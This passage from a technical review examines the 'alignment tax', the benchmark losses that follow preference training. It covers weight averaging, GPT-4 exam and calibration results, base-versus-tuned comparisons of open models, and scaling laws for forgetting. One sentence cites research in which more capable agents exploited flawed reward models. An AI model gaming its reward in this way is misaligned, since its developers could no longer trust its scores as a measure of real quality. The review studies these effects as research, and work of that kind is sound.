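where F is a function that increases with its input. The averaged classifier is as accurate as a single one with 2n² ÷ (n + n₀) features. With ten features each and none in common, that comes to 20. With five in common it is about 13, and with all ten in common it is 10, so averaging gains nothing. Two classifiers with different features are less likely to fail on the same input, which is why the average does better.

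If the two tasks are unrelated, the features of one are no use for the other, and averaging changes neither accuracy. The researchers applied this reasoning to the network's layers. The early layers represent basic properties of the text, such as word meanings, which are useful both for reading tests and for scoring well on a reward model. The later layers are more specialized, so averaging should help most in the early layers, as it did in the experiment.

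However, the simplified model can't explain the shape of the tradeoff curve. In that model, averaging never makes either task worse, but in the experiments a larger share of old weights eventually lowered the reward. The early-layer result also has a simpler possible explanation. RLHF may have changed those layers in ways that damaged the model without raising the reward. Restoring the old weights would then improve both capabilities and reward, whether or not the two models used different features.

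### Tests on two 7B models

To check the method on larger models, Lin and colleagues applied it to two public models that other developers had already trained with preference data. Zephyr-7B-β is based on Mistral-7B and was trained on preference data with DPO. Zephyr-7B-Gemma is based on Google's Gemma-7B. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4. In the table, each arrow runs from the original model's score to the score of the averaged version, which uses a separate share for each part of the network.

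| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 → 9.32 | 11.3 → 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 → 38.93 | 41.15 → 42.45 |
| Common sense (% correct) | 66.34 → 66.55 | 66.3 → 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 → 37.23 | 38.09 → 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, but most of them only slightly. Reading improved the most, by 1.5 and 1.3 points. The win rates are based on the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, so even the larger gain is equivalent to about ten prompts. These results avoid one weakness of the 3B experiment, which used the same kind of reward score as both the training target and the measure of success. Here an outside judge found the averaged models at least as good.

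The table doesn't include scores from before DPO, so we can't tell from it what share of the loss averaging recovered. The chart for Zephyr-7B-β covers the whole range of averages, from the model before DPO to the model after it, and its reading scores reach about 42. DPO therefore lowered this model's reading score by at most about 5 points, and averaging restored 1.5 of them. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't eliminate the alignment tax.

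The 3B model's reading score fell by about 6 points and the 7B model's by perhaps 5 or less, but this is not good evidence of a size trend because the models also differ in their pretraining, preference data and training algorithm. DPO did less damage than RSF even at 3B, so the algorithm alone could explain the 7B model's smaller loss. OpenAI and Anthropic each found losses in this size range in 2022, so the results fit either company's pattern. The two companies' findings disagree above 10 billion parameters, which these results don't cover.

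### Later work on merging

Researchers now usually call this technique model merging, a term that also covers combining several fine-tuned models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) applies it to loss of calibration, which Lin and colleagues didn't measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives an 80 percent probability are correct about 80 percent of the time. The paper argues that this loss is a central part of the alignment tax, and reports that averaging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version restores calibration while keeping or improving accuracy.

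Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for poor calibration, divides all of a model's scores by the same number. This makes the model more or less confident but leaves its first choice unchanged, so it can't improve accuracy. Averaging changes the model's weights and can therefore change its answers too.

Another difference is that the 2025 paper mixes in weights from the pretrained model, whereas Lin and colleagues used weights from after supervised fine-tuning. Only the pretrained weights can undo damage from that stage. But "instruction-tuned" is a broad label that includes models with no preference training, so the 2025 paper's result is only indirect evidence about RLHF.

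*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes merging preference-trained models with base models as a low-compute way to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. It also covers merging several models trained on different preference data, and DARE, a method that randomly discards some parameters before merging.

The OpenLLaMA experiments didn't examine that balance closely enough. Averaging in the old weights can bring back old behavior along with old abilities, much as OpenAI's replay made its models less truthful on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues measured alignment with a single reward, trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, so an averaged model could become more helpful but less careful about dangerous requests and still get the same score. Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately at each value of α would show whether that happens.

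## Later models scored before and after RLHF: GPT-4 and open model families

Lin and colleagues' models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is too few to settle whether large models lose more or less capability than small ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares a much more capable model before and after RLHF. On a set of exams written for people, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent. Later studies of open models include models with up to a trillion parameters, but their results depend heavily on how the researchers prompted and sampled the models.

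### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI gave the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of exams such as the SAT and Advanced Placement (AP) tests. Each prompt began with sample questions from a similar exam, with explanations and correct answers. The model then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose an answer. OpenAI concluded that RLHF doesn't significantly affect the base model's capability.

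Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. The AP Calculus BC score fell by nine percentage points, but that exam has only 45 multiple-choice questions, so the drop is about four questions. With that many questions, a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about seven points. A change on a single exam is therefore weak evidence about that subject, and the average across exams is more informative.

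The sample questions in the prompt also matter, because they show the base model what to do. Anthropic's 13B and 52B models likewise scored about the same with and without RLHF when their prompts included examples. GPT-4's result is consistent with InstructGPT's losses, because some of the largest losses were in translation and in extracting short answers from a passage, which the exam comparison didn't cover.

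GPT-4 is also only one data point on how capability loss varies with model size, and OpenAI disclosed neither its size nor its training recipe. The flat average could therefore come from the model's scale, from a remedy such as mixing in pretraining text, or from the choice of tests.

RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by recording the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. It then grouped the answers by confidence and checked how many in each group were right. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but OpenAI wrote that post-training hurt the match significantly.

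An accuracy score can miss this kind of loss. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 70 percent before RLHF and 98 percent after. It chooses the same letter both times. If it becomes equally confident in its wrong answers, its accuracy stays the same, but a user can no longer tell from its confidence which answers to check.

Truthfulness improved after RLHF, as it had for most of the InstructGPT models. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version scored much higher. OpenAI noted that it hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained any of the test's questions.

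### Open models from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters

Several developers release both the base and finished versions of a model, so outsiders can compare them. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 16 models in five families and reported a large advantage for base models in some settings. Other researchers have cited the paper as evidence of an alignment tax on reasoning.

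Two of the benchmarks test mathematics. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems, and Math-500 has 500 harder ones. A problem counts as solved if any of 20 attempts gives the right answer. The table gives the base model's score before each arrow and the instruction-tuned model's score after it. It lists the models roughly from smallest to largest, ending with the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | Math-500 |
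|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 → 84.8 | 83.3 → 85.8 | 73.8 → 79.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 → 72.0 | 93.3 → 90.1 | 70.2 → 81.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 → 61.9 | 73.9 → 81.3 | 33.6 → 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 → 67.9 | 93.0 → 96.1 | 83.0 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 → 67.0 | 96.2 → 97.4 | 85.2 → 84.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 → 58.2 | 95.4 → 91.5 | 53.2 → 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 → 69.9 | 97.1 → 95.8 | 86.0 → 89.4 |
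| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 → 67.6 | 97.9 → 95.8 | 89.0 → 88.6 |

The scores in the first column can't be a fair measure of arithmetic. After instruction tuning, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 84.8, while Kimi-K2, which is more than a thousand times its size, scored 67.6. With eight examples in the prompt, Kimi-K2 scored 95.8. The column looks like a more extreme version of OpenAI's 2022 table, since every model with 8 billion parameters or more lost between 27 and 33 points and the three smaller ones lost at most 14.5.

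The researchers required the instruction-tuned models to write their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, whereas the base models could answer freely and a small additional language model extracted their answers. Some of the large models' failures when given no examples may therefore have come from not producing a usable answer in the required format.

Munjal and colleagues also generated the 20 attempts differently for the two kinds of model. For the base models, they took the 20 most probable first tokens and had the model continue from each one, which produces 20 different solutions. For the instruction-tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, a setting that leaves hardly any randomness in the model's choices. If one token would normally have a 60 percent probability and another 40 percent, the model picks the second only about once in 3,300 times at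 this temperature, so most of the 20 attempts will be nearly identical.

Varying the attempts makes a big difference to the score. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20. If it repeats the same attempt 20 times, the chance stays at 10 percent. Munjal and colleagues wanted to see how well base models do with a stronger sampling strategy and left tests with identical sampling to future work, so their results don't measure how much ability instruction tuning removed.

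The scores with eight examples are more useful, although the sampling still favors the base models. Seven of the eight differences are under four points in either direction. The three largest models all lost 1.3 to 3.9 points, while four of the five smaller ones gained. This is weak evidence against the idea that losses disappear with size. It is weak because the three largest models come from three different families and most of the large models' scores are already above 95.

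On Math-500, instruction tuning helped small models most. Qwen3 gained 5.2 points at 0.6B, did not change at 8B and lost 0.8 points at 14B. Llama3 gained 30.6 points at 3B and 3.6 at 70B. In Anthropic's 2022 results, by contrast, small models lost points and large ones gained them.

Differences in training could explain this reversal. "Instruction-tuned" covers everything a developer did after pretraining, including SFT, preference training and any reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Developers now have large collections of math problems written for this stage, so a small model may learn much of its mathematics then. InstructGPT's training had no such focus on the tested skills. A higher Math-500 score can therefore hide a loss from preference training, and comparing only the base and instruction-tuned versions isn't enough to determine how much each stage contributed.

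Results also differ between families at the same size. With no examples in the prompt, SmolLM-3B lost 14.5 points on GSM8K, while Llama3-3B gained 5.2. Both gained on Math-500, but Llama3-3B gained almost three times as much. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore make losses appear to rise or fall with size.

The choice of grading program can also change the result. The Math-500 scores in the table come from Math-Verify. Qwen3-14B's loss was 0.8 points under that program but 10.8 under the researchers' other grader. In manual checks, the researchers found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a slightly different formatting command for the fraction. Both graders rejected another correct answer, the letter C, because the answer key had it in parentheses.

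The paper's third comparison, on MedCalc, is harder to trust. This test has over 1,000 clinical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's record. Base models did better in six of the eight comparisons without examples. However, the published scores of the 3B SmolLM and Llama3 base models match to two decimals in six of seven categories. The 0.6B Qwen3 base model's scores with one example also match the 8B model's scores without examples in every category. At least some of these rows must be copying errors.

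Many varied attempts also help more on some clinical questions than on others. The 0.6B Qwen3 base model scored 93 percent on diagnosis questions but only 5 percent on questions about dates. Diagnostic scores are often small whole numbers, so 20 different guesses will often include the right one, while a date is much harder to guess by luck.

Munjal and colleagues also reported that instruction-tuned models scored much lower on altered, harder versions of math problems. Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2 percent on Math-500 to 76.3 percent on the altered set. But they didn't report base-model scores on that set, so the harder problems alone could explain the drop.

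### Stronger preference training on Llama and Qwen

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need to hold the earlier stages fixed. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same conversations and then applied DPO with the same preference data. Llama's score on GSM8K rose, while Qwen's fell sharply.

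The researchers used DPO to train only a small part of each model, an added layer called an adapter. They made the adapter by copying the model's bottom layer, placed it in front of the original layers, and set it up so that at first it passed its input through unchanged. The model can process a prompt with or without the adapter, and in each case it produces a score for every possible next token.

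A setting called λ controls how the model combines the two:

combined score = λ × (score with adapter) + (1 − λ) × (score without adapter).

The formula gives the SFT model at λ = 0 and the DPO model at λ = 1. At λ = 2, it doubles the adapter's change to each token's score, so a token that scores 1.0 without the adapter and 1.5 with it gets a combined score of 2.0.

This procedure approximates changing the KL penalty without training again. In theory, the best model under a KL penalty with coefficient β gives a reply y a probability proportional to

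π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) ÷ β ),

where π_ref is the starting model and r is the reward. Dividing β by λ multiplies the exponent by λ. A reply that preference training made four times as probable would become 16 times as probable at λ = 2, and twice as probable at λ = 0.5, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. So λ = 2 roughly corresponds to halving the KL penalty. It is only an approximation because the model combines scores one token at a time instead of over whole replies.

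The table shows accuracy without examples in the prompt.

| λ | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen | MMLU, Llama | MMLU, Qwen | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 57.0 | 82.2 | 59.8 | 71.4 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 59.8 | 70.8 | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| 1 (DPO) | 60.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 | 70.4 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1.5 | 57.9 | 69.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 54.7 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

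At the strength the researchers actually trained, Llama gained 3.6 points on GSM8K and Qwen lost 9.5. Llama's gain is only about twice its standard error, but Qwen's loss is far too large to be sampling error. At λ = 2, Llama scored 2.3 points below its starting score and Qwen 16.7 points below. Zhu and colleagues wrote that reasoning ability "decreases slightly" with stronger alignment, but that doesn't fit Llama's gain at the trained strength or the size of Qwen's losses.

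Scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, changed by no more than about two points in either model, and TruthfulQA scores rose in both. As with InstructGPT, the largest loss came on a test that requires a written reply, so some of it could come from the form of the answer. Qwen's starting score of 82.2 also casts more doubt on Munjal and colleagues' figures for prompts without examples. They recorded only 67.9 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, a newer and slightly larger model, even with 20 attempts per problem.

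The same value of λ doesn't mean the same amount of preference training in both models. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to difficult requests, DPO raised Llama's win rate from 3.6 to 24.4 percent and Qwen's from 8.3 to 45.1 percent. Qwen changed more, so one might expect it to lose more.

A fairer comparison is between Llama at λ = 1 and Qwen at λ = 0.5, where their win rates rose by similar amounts (20.8 and 22.2 points). At these settings, Llama gained 3.6 points on GSM8K and Qwen lost 4.5, so the difference between the families is smaller but remains. However, the judge was a Qwen model and may have overrated Qwen's answers.

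Qwen also started with a much higher GSM8K score, so its score had more room to fall. Its mathematical skill may have depended on habits that general preference data doesn't reward, such as a particular way of setting out a solution. The experiment can't test this explanation.

The adapter may also be partly responsible for Qwen's mathematics loss. Zhu and colleagues trained complete models with DPO too, and compared the two approaches on MT-Bench, where a judge rates the answers to an opening request and a follow-up. Training the complete Qwen model raised its follow-up rating from 7.01 to 7.80, but the adapter lowered it to 6.70, and to 5.58 at λ = 2. They didn't report GSM8K scores for the fully trained models, so it is unclear whether the mathematics loss would have been smaller without the adapter.

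In one of their examples of the follow-up loss, the model solved a puzzle about five executives' parked cars. When it was then asked to list the car colors from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and listed colors popular with car buyers. The researchers suspected that the loss occurred because the preference data contained only single-turn conversations. A second pass through the multi-turn conversations before DPO raised the follow-up ratings.

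### Reinforcement learning and factual recall

Zhu and colleagues used DPO rather than PPO, so their results are only partly comparable with those from 2022. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a model for being right, so it could raise benchmark scores where RLHF lowers them. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) found such a rise in factual recall, an ability that many researchers expected this training to harm.

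They compared eight pairs of released models, each with an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Their tests included PopQA, which covers facts, many of them obscure, and MedConceptsQA, which covers the meanings of medical codes. On MedConceptsQA, DeepSeek's instruction-tuned model V3 scored 54.1 percent and its reasoning model R1 scored 77.8 percent.

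Medical codes form a hierarchy, which helps explain the gap. Code 57.95, for example, means replacement of a urinary catheter. A reasoning model can find the description by recalling the chapter, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure. An instruction-tuned model tends to guess the description directly. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to work through the hierarchy step by step, V3's score rose to 71.7 percent and R1's to 79.2, which cut the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5. V3 evidently had much of the knowledge already but didn't retrieve it when asked directly.

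The table compares models of different sizes within the Qwen3 family. Each value is the reasoning model's score minus the instruction-tuned model's, in points. "Guided" means the prompt included an instruction to recall related facts or codes before answering.

| Qwen3 size | PopQA, direct | PopQA, guided | Medical codes, direct | Medical codes, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | +3.2 | 0.0 | +6.2 | +1.5 |
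| 30B | +5.8 | +1.0 | +10.0 | −1.3 |
| 235B | +6.5 | +2.6 | +9.9 | −5.1 |

The reasoning models scored higher at every size when asked a direct question, and the two larger ones led by more. A guided prompt removed most of the lead, and the 235B reasoning model fell behind on medical codes. As in Anthropic's few-shot tests, the apparent size of the benefit depended on how much the prompt helped the other model.

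Both models in each of these pairs were trained further after pretraining, and their training methods differ, so comparing them doesn't measure a loss or gain from the base model. For the Qwen2.5-32B family, Zhang and colleagues also scored the base model on medical codes.

| Qwen2.5-32B version | Direct question | Free explanation | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
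| Reasoning | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

Scores rose from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model under every prompt. But the guided prompt nearly doubled the base model's score, so its score of 22.1 on direct questions mostly reflects a failure to use stored knowledge. The guided prompt also cut the instruction-tuned model's lead over the base model from 15.8 points to 6.5.

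To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences, the researchers ran a controlled experiment on the 8B and 30B Qwen3 instruction-tuned models. They trained the models on facts that the models couldn't recall and that probably hadn't appeared in pretraining, since the subject and answer never occurred together in a large body of text. They tested them on facts that occur often in such text but that the models had failed to recall in three tries. The two sets involved different kinds of relation, so learning the first couldn't directly teach the second.

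After reinforcement learning, the 8B model scored 10.1 percent on the test questions and the 30B model scored 7.05 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised their scores to only 0.96 and 0.64 percent. Reinforcement learning apparently made the models better at retrieving information they had already stored.

The researchers then varied the training method on the 8B model to find out which part mattered. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers, written once at the start, gave 2.40 percent. The same method gave 9.62 percent when the model kept writing new answers during training, close to the result of full reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from training on fresh answers. But fresh answers alone don't prevent capability losses. Lin and colleagues' rejection sampling also used them in each round, but with a reward for preferred replies, and it badly damaged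 translation.

This experiment is a limited test of the alignment tax because it used only questions that the models had got wrong, so scores could only go up. If training had also made the model forget facts it used to recall, the result would look the same. Detecting that loss would require questions that the model answered correctly before training.

Zhang and colleagues did find a loss on easier questions in another test. The model received two patent codes and had to trace each one up the classification to the nearest category that contains both. Path accuracy was scored from 0 to 1. On two-step paths, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 overtook V3 at four steps and led by 0.107 at six. Each difficulty level had only 20 questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

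### Predicting what people will do

A base model learns to predict text by people who bargain, bluff and hold grudges, while preference training rewards replies that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether preference training therefore makes models worse at predicting human behavior. It compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models from 23 families, where "aligned" usually meant both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

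The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller recommends a product to a buyer 20 times and earns money from every sale, whether the product is good or bad. Buyers learn from experience whether to trust the seller. The researchers gave each model the history of the game, recorded the probability it assigned to each choice, and measured how well those probabilities correlated with people's actual decisions.

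The base model did better than the aligned one in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, with each pair of models counted up to once for each of the four types of game. Prompt format doesn't explain this. The base model still did better five times as often as the aligned one when both received the same plain text, and the ratio was slightly higher when both received the aligned model's chat format.

Aligned models predicted simpler decisions better than base models did. They beat the base models about four times as often as they lost to them on single-round games, and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. In single-round games, their predictions were closer to what game theory recommends, which people also tended to follow. In longer games, people retaliate and return favors, and the aligned models predicted this less well.

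Shapira and colleagues report that the base models' advantage in the longer games grows with model size. Among the newer studies, this is the clearest case of a loss that increases with scale, but it concerns a different ability from the ones OpenAI tested in 2022. It is closer to Anthropic's finding that RLHF made models worse at predicting text from Stack Overflow. Such a loss may not matter much to a company that sells an assistant, but it matters more to researchers who use language models in place of human subjects.

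This result went the same way in most model families, unlike the mathematics results. Base models won 82 comparisons to 15 among Qwen models and 17 to 0 among Llama models, but only 5 to 3 among SmolLM models.

### Models without a public base version

All of these comparisons require access to the base model or to scores that its developer has published, which is why Munjal and colleagues tested only models with public weights. If a company offers only the finished assistant and publishes no base scores, outsiders can test the assistant but can't tell whether the base model was better at anything. For GPT-4, they have only the figures that OpenAI chose to report.

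Some developers of open models publish base scores, but these have become harder to interpret. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open base model, found that the quality and length of the worked examples in a prompt can substantially change a base model's score. On Math-500, examples with longer solutions generally helped. On harder problems, examples can limit how long the model reasons, and some base models can solve such problems without examples.

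The developers therefore gave their model many attempts at each hard problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. NVIDIA similarly reported a score for its base model Nemotron-3-Super on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, with 32 attempts per problem. Comparing such a score with an assistant's single-attempt score would make almost any training look harmful.

The AliceAI report also describes a reasoning stage in the base model's training. A base model already trained to reason differs from the base models of 2022, so the same loss in points does not measure the same thing in both.

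## Why the two 2022 experiments disagree about size

Among OpenAI's models, the 175B model usually lost the most from plain PPO. Anthropic's 13B and 52B models gained on average in zero-shot tests and showed little net change when the prompt included examples. Later comparisons of released models can't show which trend is more typical, because developers trained their models differently. The two 2022 experiments also differed in nearly every choice that could affect a benchmark score.

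### The two designs

The last column of the table is inference, because neither company measured how any of these differences changes the link between model size and benchmark losses.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Possible effect on the size trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | seven, from 13M to 52B | both trends could be right if losses shrink up to 52B and grow beyond it |
| Stage before PPO | two passes through contractors' answers | context distillation, no SFT | SFT hurt OpenAI's smallest model most often, so it should make losses shrink with size |
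| Reward model | 6B for every size | either 52B for every size or the same size as the model | could hurt OpenAI's largest model; if sizes matched, could hurt Anthropic's smallest |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 | should lower OpenAI's losses overall; no clear effect on the trend |
| Prompts | 31,000, each used about eight times | 506,000 | repetition could hurt OpenAI's largest model if it memorizes faster |
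| Harmlessness data | no separate set; helpfulness came first | 44,000 of 140,000 comparisons | could hurt Anthropic's small models most |
| Length of training | same at every size | longer for large models | could add forgetting in Anthropic's large models, or practice at following instructions |
| Benchmarks with the clearest results | reading and translation | science questions, exams, common sense | large models have more to lose on OpenAI's tests; small ones are near guessing on some of Anthropic's |
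| Scoring | mostly written replies | mostly choices among options | could hurt OpenAI's largest model if it adopts the new style of reply more fully |

The model sizes in the two experiments overlap only between 1.3 and 52 billion parameters, a range that includes two of OpenAI's models. From 1.3B to 6B, OpenAI's average capability loss fell in few-shot tests but rose in zero-shot tests. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's 175B model, which is more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest.

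OpenAI's stronger KL penalty and its supervised stage make its result harder to explain. The size of its reward model is a more plausible explanation. At 6B parameters, the reward model was larger than the smallest model it trained but far smaller than the largest, and a large model may be good at finding replies that a much smaller reward model overrates. The evidence for this is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026), a single-author preprint, cites research in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards. It also cites a study in which the harm from over-optimizing a reward model depended on the reward model's size but only weakly on the size of the model being trained. If that holds generally, OpenAI's reward model would have harmed all three of its models about equally, but the study covered only two sizes of trained model.

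### HellaSwag, the shared benchmark

Both companies tested their models on HellaSwag. The table shows how far OpenAI's zero-shot scores moved from GPT-3's, in percentage points.

| Training | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| PPO-ptx | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

When training includes pretraining text, the gain grows with model size, as in Anthropic's results. It grows even faster as a share of the questions GPT-3 got wrong, from 0.7 percent at 1.3B to 5 percent at 6B and 12 percent at 175B. The 2.3-point difference between the smallest and largest gains is about 2.5 times its standard error, though each score comes from one training run. The gains were much the same when the prompt included worked examples, whereas Anthropic's average gain disappeared under that condition.

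However, Anthropic's large models improved on HellaSwag without any pretraining text in the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's plain PPO is the closer match to that method, and it lowered the 175B model's score by 3.8 points. The choice of benchmarks can't explain these opposite results, so the cause must be in the training, the details of the scoring, or the differences between a 175B model and a 52B one.

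The size trend in OpenAI's own results does depend on the benchmark. Plain PPO's losses show no clear trend on HellaSwag, but on the three tests that score written replies, the 175B model lost the most with either kind of prompt. Even with PPO-ptx, zero-shot losses on DROP grew from 3.0 points at 1.3B to 12.3 at 175B. A researcher who tested the PPO-ptx models only on HellaSwag would conclude that larger models benefit more from RLHF, while testing them only on zero-shot DROP would lead to the opposite conclusion.

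A larger model may learn the preferred style of reply more thoroughly and so lose more on a test that expects exact wording. Nobody has tested this on the 2022 models, but *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) shows how much of an apparent loss can come from style. Han trained one model to give shorter Korean answers with less formatting, which cut the median reply from at least 1,329 characters to 152. In answers about investments, the model then included warnings, such as that the customer could lose money, about 22 percentage points less often.

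Han also had the original model and the restyled one write replies of the same assigned length. The gap shrank to 3 to 5 points at 400 characters or more, and was indistinguishable from zero at 200 or fewer. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from shorter replies. The evidence is limited because Han tested one model size and couldn't later confirm which version had produced each set of replies. Still, the same control would help with benchmarks like DROP. Kotha and colleagues, whom Han cites, argue more generally that fine-tuning changes how a model infers its task without removing its knowledge.

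### Whether larger models forget less

Bai and colleagues thought their large models did well partly because larger models forget less. Most evidence on how model size affects forgetting comes from fine-tuning without human preferences.

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) mainly studied image classifiers already trained on about 14 million labeled pictures. In the main experiment, each classifier learned to distinguish five kinds of picture, including airplanes and cats, and then five others, including dogs and ships. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 percent accuracy on the first task while learning the second, while a model of the same type with 86.7 million parameters lost less than half a percent.

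The researchers repeated the second stage with different learning rates and recorded scores throughout, so they could compare how much of the old task each model retained at the same accuracy on the new one. Larger models again retained more of the old task, so their advantage didn't come simply from learning less of the new one.

A higher starting score doesn't explain the benefit of pretraining either. When the researchers stopped training the pretrained models on the first task early, so that their accuracy matched that of models without pretraining, the pretrained models still forgot less. Without pretraining, size made no clear difference to forgetting. The researchers suggested that the internal representations of different categories are further apart in large pretrained models, so changes to one disturb the others less.

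These experiments measure the loss of a skill learned in fine-tuning, whereas RLHF mostly causes losses of skills learned in pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested for the loss of pretrained skills. They fine-tuned the classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, or on photographs of house numbers, then retested them on the original task of sorting pictures into about 26,000 categories. The table shows accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest models of two types.

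| Model | Parameters | Before | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet26 | 14.0M | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet200 | 62.6M | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |
| ViT-xS | 5.7M | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B | 86.7M | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |

The largest vision transformer (ViT-B) kept much more of its accuracy than the smallest. The ResNets, which use an older design, lost nearly all of theirs after training on house numbers. The larger ResNet lost more points than the smaller one, 44.3 against 37.9, only because it had started higher.

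Their test of language models was preliminary. They trained models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the best combined accuracy on the two rose with model size. But larger models predict almost any text better, so a higher combined score doesn't show that they forgot less.

Other research is also mixed. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that making networks wider considerably reduces forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites a case where longer training eliminated the benefit of scale, and argues that the effect of size depends on how much a network learns new internal features. Anthropic trained its large models for longer, so if its results are due to these models resisting forgetting, that resistance must have persisted despite the extra training.

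### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied language models systematically. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, scientific papers and program code. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text in the mix from zero to 5 percent, for 1,500 runs in total. To measure forgetting, they recorded how much worse each model became at predicting its pretraining text. The increase in its prediction loss closely followed

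A × D^β ÷ ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of new tokens, p is the share of pretraining text, and the other letters are constants fitted for each kind of text. Because α was positive for all 12, the formula predicts less forgetting in larger models.

For program code, the fitted values were A = 85, B = 1,512, α = 0.61, β = 0.33 and E = 0.05. With 30 million tokens of code and no pretraining text, the first term is 0.57 for the smallest model and 0.07 for the largest. Increases of this size lower the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 43 percent and 7 percent on average, respectively. The constant E adds 0.05 at every model size.

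Mixing in 1 percent pretraining text makes 1 + B × p about 16, which reduces this term as much as making the model 16 times larger. The two values fall to 0.10 and 0.01. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that a mix greatly reduces forgetting, and it would also explain why differences between sizes shrink with a mix. But without the mix, the formula predicts the largest losses in the smallest model, the reverse of OpenAI's results under plain PPO.

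Bethune and colleagues provide the best support for Anthropic's explanation, but their largest model was slightly smaller than OpenAI's smallest. They also trained their models to predict new text, whereas RLHF rewards replies that people like, and they measured prediction loss instead of benchmark scores. Applying the formula to a 175B model trained with PPO would extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

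### Models with more to lose

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite trend for models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took four sizes of BLOOMZ, an open model that already follows instructions, and trained each on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. Between tasks, they tested the models on exam questions (MMLU), reasoning and reading comprehension. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the starting score, averaged over the five stages.

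The table shows the scores before training and after the last stage, along with the average forgetting. RACE (the reading test) and MMLU both have four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 on each.

| BLOOMZ size | MMLU score | MMLU forgetting | RACE score | RACE forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% |
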